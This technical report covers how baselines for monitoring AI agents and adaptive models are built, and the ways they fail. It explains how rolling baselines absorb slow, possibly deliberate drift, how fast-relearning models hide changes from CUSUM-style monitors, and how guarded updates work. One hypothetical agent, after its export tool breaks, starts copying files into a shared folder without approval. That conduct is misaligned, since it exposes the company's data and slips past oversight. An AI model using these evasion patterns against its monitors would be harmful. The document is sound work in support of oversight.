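The anomaly detector EXPoSE works with either method. It scores a new record by its average similarity to the normal records, as Schneider, Ertel and Ramos (2016), in *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection*, describe. If two calls have a similarity of 1 when they use the same tool and 0 otherwise, this average is just the tool's share of the baseline. The version with gradual decay updates its summary w after each record x by

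w_new = γ × φ(x) + (1 − γ) × w_old,

where φ(x) is the record in numerical form and γ is the weight of the newest record. The half-life is about 0.69/γ records, so a γ of 0.0002 gives about 3,500.

Schneider and colleagues compared decay with the window on five streams. The normal data changed once in one stream and several times in the others. In the longest comparison, the normal images were house-number photographs of the digit 1, then of 2, and so on up to 9. Decay scored 0.73 on this stream and the window 0.71 in balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of normal and abnormal cases that the detector classified correctly. On the other four streams, the two methods tied twice, decay scored 0.02 higher once, and the window scored 0.01 higher once. None of these differences was significant.

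The test provides little evidence about legacy behaviour, because no digit reappeared after its period in the house-number stream. Schneider and colleagues favour decay because it uses less memory and avoids sudden jumps in the score. They list the difficulty of choosing a length as a drawback only of windows, but choosing γ is similarly difficult.

Both versions forget at a constant rate whether or not anything has changed, which Schneider and colleagues call blind adaptation. They recommend informed adaptation, in which the system gives more weight to new data when a drift detector signals a change. One way to do this is ADWIN, which shortens its window when the older and newer parts differ. A monitor with informed adaptation can keep a long memory while behaviour is stable, but it is also subject to the detector's false alarms and delays.

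### Remembering what is known

Some monitors never forget that a kind of behaviour exists. In the early 2000s, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan built network monitors that learned which values each field of a data packet could take. A value seen in training scored zero, however long ago it last occurred. A value never seen in training scored

t × n / r,

where t is the time since the field last had a novel value, n is the number of training records and r is the number of different values among them. The score is high when a field has shown few values in many records and has produced nothing new for a long time.

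Suppose an agent's training log has 100,000 calls to four tools, and its last new tool appeared 40 days ago. A fifth tool then scores 40 × 100,000 / 4 = 1,000,000. If a sixth appears an hour later, it scores only about 1,000. The lower score prevents a flood of alarms after a software update that introduces many new things at once, but an intruder who acts just after such an update also gets a lower score. Calls to the retired export tool never count as unusual, because it is one of the four known tools.

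AnDri, the method in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, distinguishes the patterns it has learned from those that are active, meaning currently expected. It was built for series of measurements such as hourly traffic, and each pattern is a typical stretch of the series. Each pattern has two thresholds. The first sets how closely a new stretch must resemble the pattern to count as a full match, and stretches that fall just short count as partial matches. The second sets how well recent stretches must match on average for the pattern to be active.

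AnDri scores new data by their distance from the nearest active pattern. When a pattern no longer fits recent data, AnDri marks it inactive but keeps it, and reactivates it if the pattern returns. If no pattern is active, AnDri searches the recent data for a new one and, if it finds none, gives the latest stretch of data the maximum score.

Reviving old patterns suits seasonal behaviour. In rainfall records from Wabush, in Canada, frequent rain is unusual over the whole series but normal every August. A method that scores patterns by their overall frequency flags it as an anomaly each year. AnDri can revive last summer's pattern, although the first stretches of rain still get high anomaly scores until the pattern has matched for long enough. Operators can avoid some of these false alarms by waiting for a little more data before reporting a result.

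The comparison used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. On four single-variable datasets, AnDri's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.96, and the best competing online method scored between 0.64 and 0.84. On two datasets with many variables, AnDri matched the best competitor or scored slightly lower. During drift, it detected about as many anomalies as SAND, an older adaptive method, with fewer false alarms.

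Some of the advantage may come from the labels. In the rainfall and traffic data, the researchers defined an anomaly as a departure from what was usual for the season or the kind of day, which favours a method that learns seasonal patterns. None of the datasets was a log of tool calls, so an operator would first have to find a way to represent an agent's work as patterns.

### Monthly and yearly work

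The differences between these methods matter most for legitimate but infrequent work. Suppose a report requires 300 export calls on one day, and the agent otherwise makes 1,000 calls a day without using the export tool.

| Method | Report every month | Report every year | Tool unused for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87-day window | Two or three reports in the window | None in the window before the next report | Absent |
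| 30-day half-life | About 0.7% of the baseline before each report | About 0.0002% before each report | About 0.07%, if it began at 5% |
| Mahoney and Chan's score | Known, scores zero | Known, scores zero | Known, scores zero |
| AnDri | Kept if long enough to form a pattern | Kept if long enough to form a pattern | Kept as an inactive pattern |

A baseline with a 30-day half-life keeps enough weight on monthly work but almost none on yearly work. A one-year half-life would preserve half the weight of last year's report, but the baseline would take 12 times as long to adjust to any other change. AnDri avoids this trade-off only for longer patterns. By default, it discards groups that make up less than 1% of the training data, which is almost four days in a year, so it would discard a yearly report that takes one afternoon.

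### The best length of memory

A baseline becomes noisy if its memory is too short and out of date if it is too long. Javitz and Valdes described this problem when they explained why NIDES did not count every combination of command and file. A user with 100 commands and 1,000 files has 100,000 possible combinations. They wrote that the user would have changed jobs or possibly died before the system had collected enough data on these combinations.

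Later theory makes the trade-off exact. Suppose a monitor estimates the current mix of k tools from the last n calls, and the mix changes by at most Δ per call in total variation distance. The estimate then has an error of at most about

√(k/n) + nΔ.

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from drift. The oldest call in the window comes from a mix up to about nΔ away from today's, so this error grows with the window. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

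n = (k / 4Δ²)^(1/3).

For the four-tool agent, k is 4. If the agent drifts by one millionth per call, it drifts by 0.001 a day and would take 150 days to move by the 0.15 calculated earlier. The best window is then (4 / (4 × 10⁻¹²))^(1/3) = 10,000 calls, or ten days. The sampling error is 0.02 and the drift error is 0.01, for a total of 0.03.

These figures are bounds up to constants, so ten days is an order of magnitude, not a recommended setting. The sampling error for this mix is about 0.57/√n, compared with 2/√n in the bound. If the drift goes steadily in one direction, the drift error is half of nΔ, because the average call in the window is half as old as the oldest. With both corrections, the best window is about seven days. But clustered calls require a longer window. In the earlier example with 20 related calls per task, the calls contained 6.7 times less information than independent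 ones, which would lengthen the ten-day window to about 19 days.

The total error changes little near its minimum. Doubling the ten-day window raises the bound from 0.030 to 0.034, and halving it raises the bound to 0.033. The 87-day window that corresponds to NIDES's half-life raises it much further, to about 0.093, almost all of it from drift. By the same formula, a window that long would be best only if the agent's mix changed by about 0.014 in a year.

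A choice of 30 days may still have been reasonable for NIDES, which tracked many more categories. With 500 categories, 2,000 records a day and the same daily drift, the best window is about 40 days, equivalent to a half-life of two weeks. In some cases, the formula gives no adequate memory length. For the 100,000 combinations of command and file, with a drift of one millionth per record, even the best window has a bound of 0.88, close to the maximum distance of 1.

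Faster drift requires a shorter window, but the window shrinks less than proportionally. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the general result. For a distribution over k values that drifts by at most Δ per step, the best window is of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). No method can improve on that order of error in the worst case, however it uses the old records.

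### Choosing a window when the drift rate is unknown

An operator rarely knows Δ, and can't measure it directly when there is only one call at each moment. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved this problem, which other researchers had listed as open in 2019. Their algorithm only tests whether a longer window would help, without ever estimating the drift.

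The algorithm starts with a window of r = 1, the most recent record. At each step, it compares the last r records with the last 2r. If the two samples differ by no more than four times the sampling error expected for r records, the older data still seem useful, and the algorithm doubles r. If they differ by more, the distribution must have changed within the last 2r records, so the algorithm stops and returns r. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best that any window could guarantee, apart from a very small extra term. When nothing has drifted, the window very probably keeps doubling until it covers more than half of the data.

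The constant factor matters in practice. Suppose the four-tool agent's mix shifts suddenly by 0.15. When the last r calls all come from the new mix and the r calls before them from the old one, the two samples differ by 0.075. At r = 8,192, the threshold is 0.088 even if the sampling error is only √(k/r), which is less than the algorithm uses, so the algorithm does not detect the change. It first reacts after roughly 14,000 calls under the new mix, or two weeks. Until then, it may return a window of mostly old data. An operator could get faster reactions by setting thresholds from the agent's own stable records, but the algorithm's proof would no longer apply.

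Mazzetto and Upfal's method requires the number of categories in advance, which is awkward for an agent that gains and loses tools. Mazzetto's later algorithm removes this requirement by estimating the sampling error from the data, as the sum of the square roots of the categories' shares, divided by √r. Suppose an agent has 200 tools, but four of them make up 99% of its calls, split equally. The sum is about 3.4, compared with √200 = 14.1 for 200 equally common tools. By this measure, the agent is about as hard to profile as one with 11 or 12 equally common tools, so its baseline can use a much shorter memory than 200 equally common tools would require.

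*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) reaches a similar result for a single average, such as a model's error rate or the share of one tool. If the change between periods is at most a known Δ, the best window length is of order Δ^(−2/3). The paper's algorithm achieves the same order of error without being given Δ, by comparing each window with all the shorter ones for signs of bias.

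All three results concern how well a baseline matches the agent's current overall mix of actions. They don't account for the value of keeping a record of work that may return. A ten-day window has no record of a monthly report for most of the month. With the equivalent half-life of 3.5 days, the report makes up less than 0.02% of the baseline by the time it is next due.

An operator can avoid this problem by storing the date of each tool's last use alongside a baseline with a short memory. The baseline follows the current mix, and an analyst can use the dates to check whether a surprising export call is the first ever or the first in six months. NIDES could no longer make that distinction after it deleted a faded category, although the dates would have taken very little space to store.

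## What does a monitor miss when it, or the model it watches, adapts?

A baseline with a short memory stays close to an agent's current behaviour, but it can hide a slow change through absorption, in which the changed behaviour enters the baseline and no longer looks unusual. A monitor can also miss a change when the model it watches keeps learning, because the model may correct its errors before the monitor has counted enough of them to raise an alarm.

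### How a baseline absorbs gradual change

Suppose a monitor compares each day's share of write calls with the previous day's baseline. It then updates the baseline, giving the new day a weight of a. The update closes a fraction a of the gap g, and the next day's rise of r widens it again:

g_next = (1 − a) × g + r.

The gap stops growing when the two effects cancel out, at

g = r/a.

With a half-life of 30 days, a is about 0.0228. If the share of writes rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the gap settles near 4.4 points. An alarm set at 5 points never goes off, even if the share rises from 10% to 30% in 200 days.

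*Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) gives the same result in another form. An average of past data lags behind a steady trend by the average age of its data, which is 1/a days for a fading average and (m + 1)/2 days for a window of m days.

| Baseline | Average age of its data | Gap at 0.1 points a day | 5-point alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Grows every day | 20 points after 200 days | On day 50 |
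| 30-day half-life | 44 days | Settles at 4.4 points | Never |
| 87-day window | 44 days | Settles at 4.4 points | Never |
| 10-day window | 5.5 days | Settles at 0.55 points | Never |

A ten-day window was best for tracking a four-tool agent whose mix of tools drifts at this rate, but it also showed the least of that drift.

Whether the alarm goes off depends more on the speed of the change than on its total size. With a 30-day half-life, the share of writes has to rise by more than 0.114 points a day to set off the alarm. At 0.2 points a day, the alarm goes off after 37 days, when the share has risen by about 7 points. At 0.12 points a day, it goes off after 132 days, when the share has risen by almost 16 points. An overnight jump of 6 points sets off the alarm at once.

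These figures leave out daily noise. With 1,000 independent calls a day, the share of writes varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points. By the end of the 200 days, this noise would push the 4.4-point gap over the limit on about a third of days. An operator who counted these alarms over a month could detect the drift, but one who judged each alarm separately might dismiss them all as noise. With a ten-day window, these alarms would be very rare.

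NIDES could absorb slow change into both a user's long-term profile and its record of how much that user normally varied, because old data faded from both. A steady gap between the user's recent behaviour and the profile would therefore have come to count as normal within a few months.

A more sophisticated baseline can make the problem worse. Nau describes linear exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and slope of a series and projects both forward. If the trend is steady, the projection catches up with it, and the gap between the projection and the data shrinks to zero. An operator can still set a limit on the estimated slope, since 0.1 points a day amounts to 3 points a month, or on the total change since the agent's approval.

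A baseline can absorb deliberate slow change in the same way as accidental drift.

### A rolling reference and a fixed one

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) tested this effect on simulated agents. Each agent had two safe tools, two moderately risky ones and two risky ones. The first 50 steps served as a record of normal behaviour. In the main scenario, the agent's mix of tool calls then shifted steadily over 250 steps, from 75% safe, 20% moderately risky and 5% risky to 15% safe, 75% moderately risky and 10% risky.

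Two scores tracked the change. The rolling score compared the mix of tools in a 30-step window with the agent's accumulating history, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The fixed score used only the first 50 steps as its reference. The rolling score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its original mix and the fixed score kept rising.

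| Change in the agent | Rolling score, peak | Rolling score, end | Fixed score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use of moderately risky tools | 0.388 | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| Longer chains of delegation to other agents | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.389 |
| More use of moderate and risky tools after a change of context | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.213 |

The rolling score still ended above the fixed score in two of the three scenarios, but their values aren't comparable. The fixed score also includes the depth of delegation and the average risk of the tools used, which doesn't depend on the baseline. It was already 0.15 for the agent's first 50 steps. In the delegation scenario, the fixed score did better because it measured depth, which the rolling score ignored. A rolling score that measured depth might have detected the change too.

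The evidence for absorption is therefore the fall in the rolling score after its peak. Part of that fall could be chance, since a noisy score usually ends below its highest point, and Fernandez ran each scenario with only one random seed. Fernandez also gives no false-alarm rates for either score. The fixed score was slow too. In the main scenario, it did not pass 0.20 until step 256, when over 80% of the change had happened.

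Fernandez expects the rolling score to approach zero in long use, but reports no rolling scores for runs of 1,000 steps or for tests on two small pipelines. In the 1,000-step runs, the fixed score kept its sensitivity when the same change happened more slowly. In a pipeline built with the workflow tool n8n, the fixed score rose from 0.095 to 0.403 during 200 steps of drift. In the other, built with the agent software LangGraph, it passed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began, over six runs. A stand-in for the language model chose the LangGraph agent's tools with preset probabilities. These results illustrate the lag formula, but they don't show how often monitors absorb drift in deployed agents.

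### When the judge changes

A moving reference can also make a monitor report a change that never happened. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes in which people compared answers from two AI models and could reject both. Of 18 unchanged models, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.40 percentage points a month. Tracked one at a time, nearly all of these models would have seemed to be getting worse.

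The study then used pairs of other unchanged models to estimate the monthly change in voters' standards and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one a significant fall, so the correction removed most, but not all, of the apparent decline.

A language model that judges another system's work can change too, for instance when its provider updates it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes detecting this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the operator selects before monitoring starts and keeps out of all other calibration. A change in the judge alters its scores on both the anchors and new items. Because a change in the monitored system affects only the new items, a shift in the anchor scores means the judge has changed.

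### Errors from forgetting and remembering

Besides absorption, the length of a monitor's memory can cause three other errors.

| Error | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags rare legitimate behaviour | The behaviour's weight fades between one occurrence and the next | A yearly report sets off an alarm because last year's export calls have almost no weight |
| The monitor accepts an unsafe old route | The baseline still contains records from before the rules or software changed | Someone uses a retired tool at its old rate |
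| The model no longer recognises a known fault | The model retrains on recent data with no example of the fault | A sensor fault returns after two years and the model treats it as normal |

A longer memory makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. The third mostly concerns models that learn from labelled examples. Many of them follow a scheme described in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). The system detects drift and retrains on a buffer of recent data, dropping the oldest records once the buffer is full. If a fault causes one record in 1,000, a buffer of 1,000 independent records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Some methods reduce this risk by keeping the most representative records instead of only the newest.

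An outdated record can do a lot of harm, although the evidence here concerns an AI agent's own notes rather than a monitor's baseline. *GLOVE* (2026) tested an agent on FrozenLake, a small game in which the player must cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. After the second of two changes to the game, the agent failed all 200 attempts when it relied on its old memories, but succeeded in 150 of 200 when it used a method that checked those memories against the changed game.

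### A model that relearns before the alarm

Many models that process data streams adapt after deployment. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains that they may retrain from scratch when a detector signals drift, or replace only the parts that perform poorly. For example, an adaptive random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and replaces trees that start to perform badly, while the rest keep learning from each new label.

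Monitors such as CUSUM and Page-Hinkley can miss drift when the model they watch adapts to it. They add up the model's excess errors until the total reaches a threshold, and if the model relearns quickly, the errors stop before then. Minato and colleagues call this the blind spot paradox.

The test used a forest of ten trees, each with its own ADWIN detector, while a separate CUSUM monitor tracked the forest's errors. Each case consisted of two random numbers, and the correct answer depended on whether their sum was above zero. The researchers then raised this threshold, so the forest misclassified every case between the old threshold and the new one. Larger changes in the threshold caused larger jumps in the error rate. With the largest change, the error rate first jumped by 50 percentage points, but the average over the cases after the change rose by only about 2 points because the forest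 recovered so fast.

The outcome depends on which process finishes first. By the earlier estimate, the monitor needs about h/(Δ − τ) cases, where h is its threshold, Δ the jump in the error rate and τ the tolerance. If the forest recovers after W cases, the total has grown by only (Δ − τ)W on average, and from then on it tends to shrink. Chance can still carry it to the threshold in time, but Minato and colleagues proved a limit on how likely that is:

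P(alarm before recovery) ≤ W × exp(−2 × (h − s₀ − (Δ − τ)W)² / W).

Here s₀ is the total when the change occurs, and the limit applies when the threshold h is above s₀ + (Δ − τ)W, the average total at recovery. An alarm becomes less likely the further h is above that average. Suppose the error rate jumps by 33 percentage points, the tolerance is 0.01, the total starts at zero and the forest recovers after 100 cases. The average total at recovery is then 32. With a threshold of 50, the chance of an alarm before recovery is at most about 15%. With a threshold of 25, which is below the average, the formula gives no useful limit.

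To find out which part of the adaptation removes the errors, the researchers replayed each stream from the moment of change with four versions of the same forest:

- a frozen forest
- a forest whose trees could learn but which could not replace any of them
- a forest that could also make one replacement
- the usual forest, with no restrictions

Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors. The first replacement accounted for only 0.71%.

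That first replacement still had a large effect on detection. With a threshold of 50 and a 33-point jump, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest couldn't replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace them as usual. This is probably because the total came close to the threshold in many runs, so removing a few more errors was enough to prevent an alarm.

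### Why larger shifts can be harder to detect

With a threshold of 25, the monitor missed every shift that raised the error rate by less than 11 points. It missed 8% of shifts of about 33 points, but 96% of shifts of 50 points. Large shifts produce more errors per case, but they also make the forest relearn faster.

The monitor's highest total shows both effects. In a related set of tests, it averaged about 5 for shifts of 3 points, rose to about 33 for shifts of 19 to 25 points, and fell to 19 for shifts of 50 points. A threshold of 25 is therefore too high for the smallest and largest shifts. With a threshold of 50, the monitor detected fewer than 1% of shifts of any size. A threshold of 8 worked for shifts above 15 points, but would cause too many false alarms on data where the model normally makes some errors.

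Misses caused by fast relearning may have attracted little attention earlier because the changes in SEA, a standard artificial benchmark, are too small to produce them. Those changes raise the error rate by at most 21 points. In tests with a Page-Hinkley monitor at a threshold of 25, the misses began when the error rate rose by about 25 points.

The contrast was even clearer on simulated data modelled on four exchange-traded funds. Page-Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 changes when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree, a simpler model without built-in drift detectors, but none when it monitored the adaptive forest. Detections by EDDM, a variant of DDM, fell from 882 to none.

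The forest in these tests checked for drift after every case. When it checked only every 32 cases, Page-Hinkley again detected many of the changes, though it still did worse than with the single tree. The failure therefore depends on how fast the model adapts as well as on the type of monitor. In the tests, each label also arrived before the next prediction. Late labels would slow both the forest and the monitor, so they wouldn't necessarily give the monitor an advantage.

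All the models that showed this failure were groups of decision trees, and most of the shifts were abrupt. Minato and colleagues leave open whether neural networks, which learn differently, remove the evidence as quickly.

### False alarms on noisy data

Fast adaptation can also cause too many alarms. In the INSECTS data streams, a model identifies insects from real sensor readings. On one stream with a single gradual change, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when monitoring the adaptive forest and 7 when monitoring the single tree.

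The likely cause is that the forest replaces trees even when nothing has changed. On the artificial data, it did this about once every 170 cases. A new tree has had little training, so it makes a burst of errors, which the monitor can mistake for another change. On clean data, ordinary learning quickly removes these bursts, but on INSECTS, models were wrong in 16% to 26% of cases even in stable periods.

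The difference between 86 and 7 alarms comes from a single recorded stream. Minato and colleagues couldn't test whether it was statistically significant, because the single tree gives the same result every time. The tree's 7 alarms for one change were also a poor result.

According to *Adaptive Online Incremental Learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2022), a neural network's errors can stay high for a while as it adjusts to a change, and a detector may flag them as a second change. The paper's method waits until the average error and its variation have settled before it tests for drift again, so it can't report a real second change during the wait.

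### Remedies and their cost

ADWIN largely avoided the blind spot. It doesn't need errors to add up to a fixed total, so a short, sharp burst of them can trigger an alarm. On the financial data, it detected 1,063 of 1,080 changes when monitoring the adaptive forest, compared with 959 when monitoring a forest that didn't adapt.

This result has two limits. First, the models made no errors on the financial data before each change, so any burst of errors was easy to see. On the noisy INSECTS stream, ADWIN also did poorly with the adaptive forest. Second, the result depends on how often ADWIN checks. In the software library the researchers used, a separate ADWIN monitor checks every 32 cases by default. At that setting, it misses over half of shifts above 35 points if the forest's own detectors check after every case. When both check after every case, the monitor misses fewer than 5% of shifts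 above 30 points.

KSWIN, which compares two stretches of recent errors with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected every change in the financial data. On artificial streams where errors also occurred before the change, it detected 71% of the changes, compared with 93% for CUSUM, and raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 cases.

An operator who wants to keep CUSUM can lower its threshold. For shifts between 20 and 40 points, Minato and colleagues found that a threshold of about 22 detected changes reliably and kept false alarms within their limit. For shifts below 12 points, no threshold did both. When they extended the range to 50 points, most repeats of the calibration also failed, because the forest relearned so fast that reliable detection required a threshold too low to meet the false-alarm limit.

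Another option is to use a forest that doesn't adapt. Its errors persist after a change, so the monitor has time to count them. With this forest, Page-Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes in the financial data and all of the large shifts in the artificial data. But after the largest shift, the forest was right only 74.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive one.

An operator could avoid that loss by using the adaptive forest for predictions and the other forest only for monitoring. Running both requires more computing, and an alarm would show that the data have changed, not that the predictions in use are wrong.

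Minato and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, using the monitor to control when the model may adapt. The idea is related to guarded baselines, which pause their updates when alarms are frequent. Controlling only the replacement of trees would not be enough, since the monitor detected just 49 of 100 changes even when the forest could not replace any trees. The system would also have to hold back ordinary learning until the alarm, and the model would keep making errors in the meantime.

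### Models that update without labels

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to new inputs without being given the correct answers. One method, TENT, changes the model so that its predictions on those inputs become more confident.

Such updates can mislead a monitor that uses the model's uncertainty as a sign of error. For example, if the monitor counts predictions with an uncertainty above 40%, updates that make the model more confident about everything can lower the count while wrong answers increase. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses a new threshold after every update, using the same 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment.

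Their test adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test, so it still compares against the original model's error on familiar data, however often the model changes. On photographs with steadily increasing noise, TENT delayed the rise in errors past the permitted level but did not prevent it. The test detected this rise without labels, not much later than a version that used them. A simpler monitor, which treated the model's uncertainty as if it were the error, missed the rise in all but one case.

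Adaptation can also ruin a model. Schirmer and colleagues did this deliberately by setting TENT's learning rate very high. After a few updates the model gave the same answer for every image, and their test raised an alarm soon afterwards. The test was less reliable for methods that update only a model's last layer. With those methods, uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and measuring how close each image was to a typical example of its category worked better.

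The false-alarm guarantee, like that of the similar test by Amoukou and colleagues, holds only if the chosen measure keeps working after deployment. The measure kept working in nearly all of the experiments, but an operator can't check this without labels from deployment, and the method is meant for cases where there are none.

### Does a miss matter once accuracy has recovered?

If an operator needs only accurate predictions, a missed alarm may do little harm. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that a model can minimise its expected loss without identifying when the data changed. A late alarm could even do harm if it led engineers to retrain a model that had already recovered.

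The errors a model makes before it recovers still matter. If the error rate jumps by 33 percentage points and stays there for 100 cases, the model makes about 33 extra errors. This may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medical decisions. Without an alarm, nobody knows which cases to review.

A recovery in accuracy can also be misleading, because accuracy measures agreement with the labels. If a fault in the labelling system caused the change, a model that learns quickly will learn the faulty labels, and its measured accuracy will return to normal.

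In other systems, the operator mainly needs to know about the change itself. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) deals with water networks, where a leak alters the pressure in the pipes. A model that keeps learning could come to predict the new pressure accurately while the leak continues. Yet according to the paper, most leading leak detectors rely on a model's errors.

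An operator also needs to know more than that something changed. Hinder and colleagues list when the change began, how large it is, which records it affects and what explains it. An operator can't learn any of these from a model's recovered accuracy.

An AI agent that learns from its own experience could create the same difficulty. Suppose its export tool breaks, and after some failed attempts it learns to copy the files into a shared folder instead. Failures rise for a day and then return to their usual level, so a monitor that adds them up may never reach its threshold. The company still needs to know that other people can now open the files.

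## Should a baseline be frozen, updated continuously or updated under conditions?

A frozen baseline becomes stale as legitimate work changes, while a rolling baseline can absorb an attack or a fault. If an agent starts copying files into a shared folder after its export tool breaks, a monitor with a frozen baseline would flag the copying every day, even if the company had approved it. A rolling baseline would soon end those alarms, but it would do so even if nobody had approved the copying. An operator can instead update the baseline only under certain conditions, such as when alarms are rare or a person has checked the new behaviour.

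Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to record two to four weeks of an agent's behaviour as a baseline and then update it continuously. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal.

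AWS gives no data to support these periods. It also wants the monitor to catch gradual shifts, such as a slow rise in how often an agent hands cases to people, but a rolling baseline moves with such shifts. If the share of write calls rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, a weekly window lags by 0.4 points and a 30-day window by about 1.6. Neither gap is much larger than the daily noise.

### A test on industrial control systems

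Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared all three policies on SWaT (water treatment), WADI (water distribution) and HAI, which are datasets recorded at industrial test facilities. All three contain labelled attacks. The researchers used stored outputs from five detectors on each dataset, which gave 15 detector-dataset pairs, and changed only the baseline.

Most of these detectors predict or reconstruct sensor readings, and the difference between the expected and actual readings is called the residual. The baseline consists of the average μ and covariance Σ of the residuals in normal operation. The score for a residual r is

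e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ).

With a single sensor, this is half the square of the residual's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so a residual three standard deviations away scores 4.5. With p residuals, the average score in normal operation is p/2 if the baseline is accurate.

The frozen baseline came from the training data. The rolling one was recalculated every hour from a 12-hour window that had ended an hour earlier. The guarded one skipped an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's scores were above a threshold that only 0.5% of recent scores had exceeded. It could skip at most 24 updates in a row, so a lasting legitimate change could not freeze it permanently, but a long enough attack could still affect the baseline.

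On SWaT, a frozen threshold that flagged 1% of the training data flagged 78% to 80% of normal moments in the test recording for four of the five detectors. For the fifth, GeCo, it flagged only 1.3%. A frozen baseline can therefore fail as badly as AWS warns, but how quickly it fails depends on what the monitor measures.

The table shows each detector's AUC on SWaT.

| Detector | Frozen | Rolling | Guarded |
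|---|---|---|---|
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

Rolling updates made every detector worse, partly because one attack lasted ten hours and could fill most of the 12-hour window. With the guard added, FuSAGNet did better than it had without updates. TranAD and GeCo had identical results with and without the guard, which suggests that it rarely paused an update. Because the guard relies on alarms, it can't protect a baseline from an attack that triggers few of them.

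Long attacks explain much of the harm from rolling updates. When Shi and colleagues excluded the longest attack in each recording from the scoring, rolling updates had a mean AUC of 0.779 across the 15 pairs, compared with 0.700 for the frozen baseline. Operators choosing a window therefore need to consider how long an attack or fault might last. A compromised agent could misbehave for longer than the weekly window that AWS suggests.

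### Updating only where a screen advises it

Shi and colleagues also tested a screen for deciding whether to update the baseline at all, without using attack labels. It takes the median score for each hour, then the median of those hourly values, and divides that by p/2. Short attacks have little effect on a median, so a high ratio means the typical hour no longer fits the baseline. The recommendation is to keep the baseline if the ratio is below 3 and to investigate an update if it is above 10. There is no recommendation for ratios in between.

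The screen selected seven of the 15 pairs for updates. Four of these improved with guarded updates and three got slightly worse. The other eight all got worse when updated, although in four of them the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs not used to set the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Guarded updates everywhere | 0.759 | 0.747 |
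| Guarded updates where the screen advised | 0.809 | 0.805 |

Applying guarded updates to every detector-dataset pair was hardly better than never updating, because losses on some pairs cancelled the gains on others. The screen's advantage also comes mostly from a few cases. Three detectors on WADI account for about 97% of its net gain over never updating, and GeCo on SWaT accounts for about half of its gain over updating every pair.

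The screen used each whole recording before recommending whether to update, so the results show what an operator could have gained with hindsight. A live version would have to use only past data, which Shi and colleagues leave for later work. A lasting attack could also raise the typical score and cause the screen to recommend an update just when it would do the most harm.

The exact limits of 3 and 10 were barely tested, since no pair fell between them and any limits between about 2 and 62 would have given the same advice. They also worked poorly on NoBOOM, a set of short recordings from a batch chemical process. Of 17 recordings for which the screen advised an update, results improved on five, got worse on eight and barely changed on four. The windows were much shorter there, so the cause could be the process, the windows or both.

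Sometimes the alarm threshold is out of date but the baseline still works. On SWaT, NSIBF's frozen baseline still did well at ranking attack moments above normal ones, although its old threshold flagged 80% of normal moments. With a threshold set from the previous 12 hours, the same baseline flagged 3.3% of normal moments and detected 71% of attack moments. Guarded updates did worse, flagging 4.7% of normal moments and detecting 40% of attack moments. For FuSAGNet, a new threshold alone detected only 20% of attack moments, while guarded updates detected 71%. An operator can try a new threshold first, since it leaves the record of normal behaviour intact.

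### OWAD asks people to check a few cases

A guard treats a lack of alarms as evidence that new behaviour is legitimate. OWAD, the system by Han and colleagues, asks people instead, but tries to show them as few cases as possible. It works in five steps:

1. It calibrates the monitor's scores, which often crowd into a narrow range such as 0.9 to 1. Where a high score means normal, each score becomes the share of known normal cases that scored lower. A score of 0.93 becomes 0.2 if only 20% of them did.
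2. It tests for a shift by comparing histograms of old and new calibrated scores with a permutation test.
3. It looks for a mixture of many old cases and few new ones that reproduces the new histogram. The new cases in the mixture show what has become common, and the old cases left out show what may no longer be normal.
4. People label the selected new cases and remove any real anomalies.
5. It retrains the monitor on the cases that remain, while protecting old knowledge that is still valid.

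For the last step, OWAD minimises

L + λ × Σ Ω_i × (θ*_i − θ_i)²,

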